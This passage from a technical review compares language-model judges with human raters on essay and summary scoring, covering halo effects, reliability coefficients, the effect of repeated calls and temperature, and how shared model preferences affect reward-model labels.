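Sunkavalli first compared the model judges' halo on the Portuguese essays with that of human raters on the English ones. He measured halo as the correlation between a rater's scores for different qualities after adjusting statistically for the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity. It averaged 0.26 for the model judges and 0.15 for the human raters, so the model judges seemed worse.

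However, the two groups had scored different essays on different qualities. When the models scored the English essays on the same qualities as the people, the result reversed.

| | Middle model judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

There is no good evidence so far that model judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the same human raters' halo was between 0 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis.

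Developers can reduce halo in a model judge by having it score each quality in a separate call, which would be expensive to replicate with people. When six of the cheaper models did this instead of scoring all five qualities at once, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A model has no record of its earlier scores in a new call, whereas a human rater scoring an essay's grammar still remembers its argument.

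### Model and human raters compared

Song and colleagues calculated that, with two raters and two tasks of each type, the reliability of the Chinese essay scores (the generalizability coefficient) would be 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models. The study's variance components imply that differences between raters caused about two and a half times as much error for models as for people. The study had only 30 students, and its models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. The models also differed greatly in ability, which a developer could avoid by using only strong judges.

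A coefficient for model judges measures how well they agree with other models, so even a high value wouldn't show that people agree with them. Sunkavalli's study compared models with two trained human raters on four sets of English essays. The best model matched one rater's scores more closely than the other rater did on only one set.

The cases that are hard to judge may also differ between models and people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the scores that eight people and 17 small open models gave to 1,600 news summaries. They measured a summary's difficulty for each group by how far the group's scores departed from the Rasch model's predictions. When they used only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.69, but their measures of difficulty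 at only 0.09. Models had more trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, and people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent.

Difficulty ratings from three experts are noisy, which lowers the correlation. Even so, disagreement among model judges looks like a poor substitute for disagreement among people. A developer who used disagreement among models to train the spread in a distributional reward model, or to decide which pairs to send to human annotators, could easily pick the wrong cases.

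### Asking the same judge again

Developers often call a model judge several times and average the scores. As with repeated judgments from one human rater, averaging reduces only the noise, because the judge's overall severity and its particular bias for or against the response are the same in every call.

Averaging repeated calls to the same judge would gain little on Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, because variation between calls accounts for only 7.8% of the variance in scores. Differences between essays and their topics account for 60.2%, the judges' severity for 16.7% and interaction for 15.3%. The table gives the generalizability coefficients calculated from these shares.

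| Scores averaged for each essay | When the level of the score matters | When only the ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One judge, ten calls | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| One judge, unlimited calls | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Ten judges, one call each | 0.94 | 0.96 |

(The ranking column assumes that the same judges score every essay.)

Much of the variation between calls comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and all of that variation, depending on the judge. For some judges, a single call at temperature zero can therefore give a developer most of the benefit of repeated calls.

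The judge's remaining preferences matter more in reward learning than in essay grading. In a large pool of people, opposite tastes cancel out, but if one model supplies every label and dislikes lists, the reward model learns to treat lists as a flaw. Suppose steady differences between judges make up 5% of the variance in labels, as in the earlier example of forty contractors. Then 40,000 labels from one model are equivalent to at most 20 independent labels for estimating judges' average preference about something like lists, while the same number split evenly among a thousand people is equivalent to about 13,600.

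A panel of ten models raises that limit to 200, but only if their preferences are as independent as those of ten people. Models trained on similar text, or on one another's outputs, probably share many preferences, which a bigger panel wouldn't average out.

Adding people may help more. For both kinds of essay that Song and colleagues studied, one human and two models gave more reliable scores than three models. But for email replies, one human and two models were less reliable than one human and one model. All raters were weighted equally, so the second model reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third. A developer who adds a few human labels to a large set of model labels will have the same problem, unless the human labels get extra weight.
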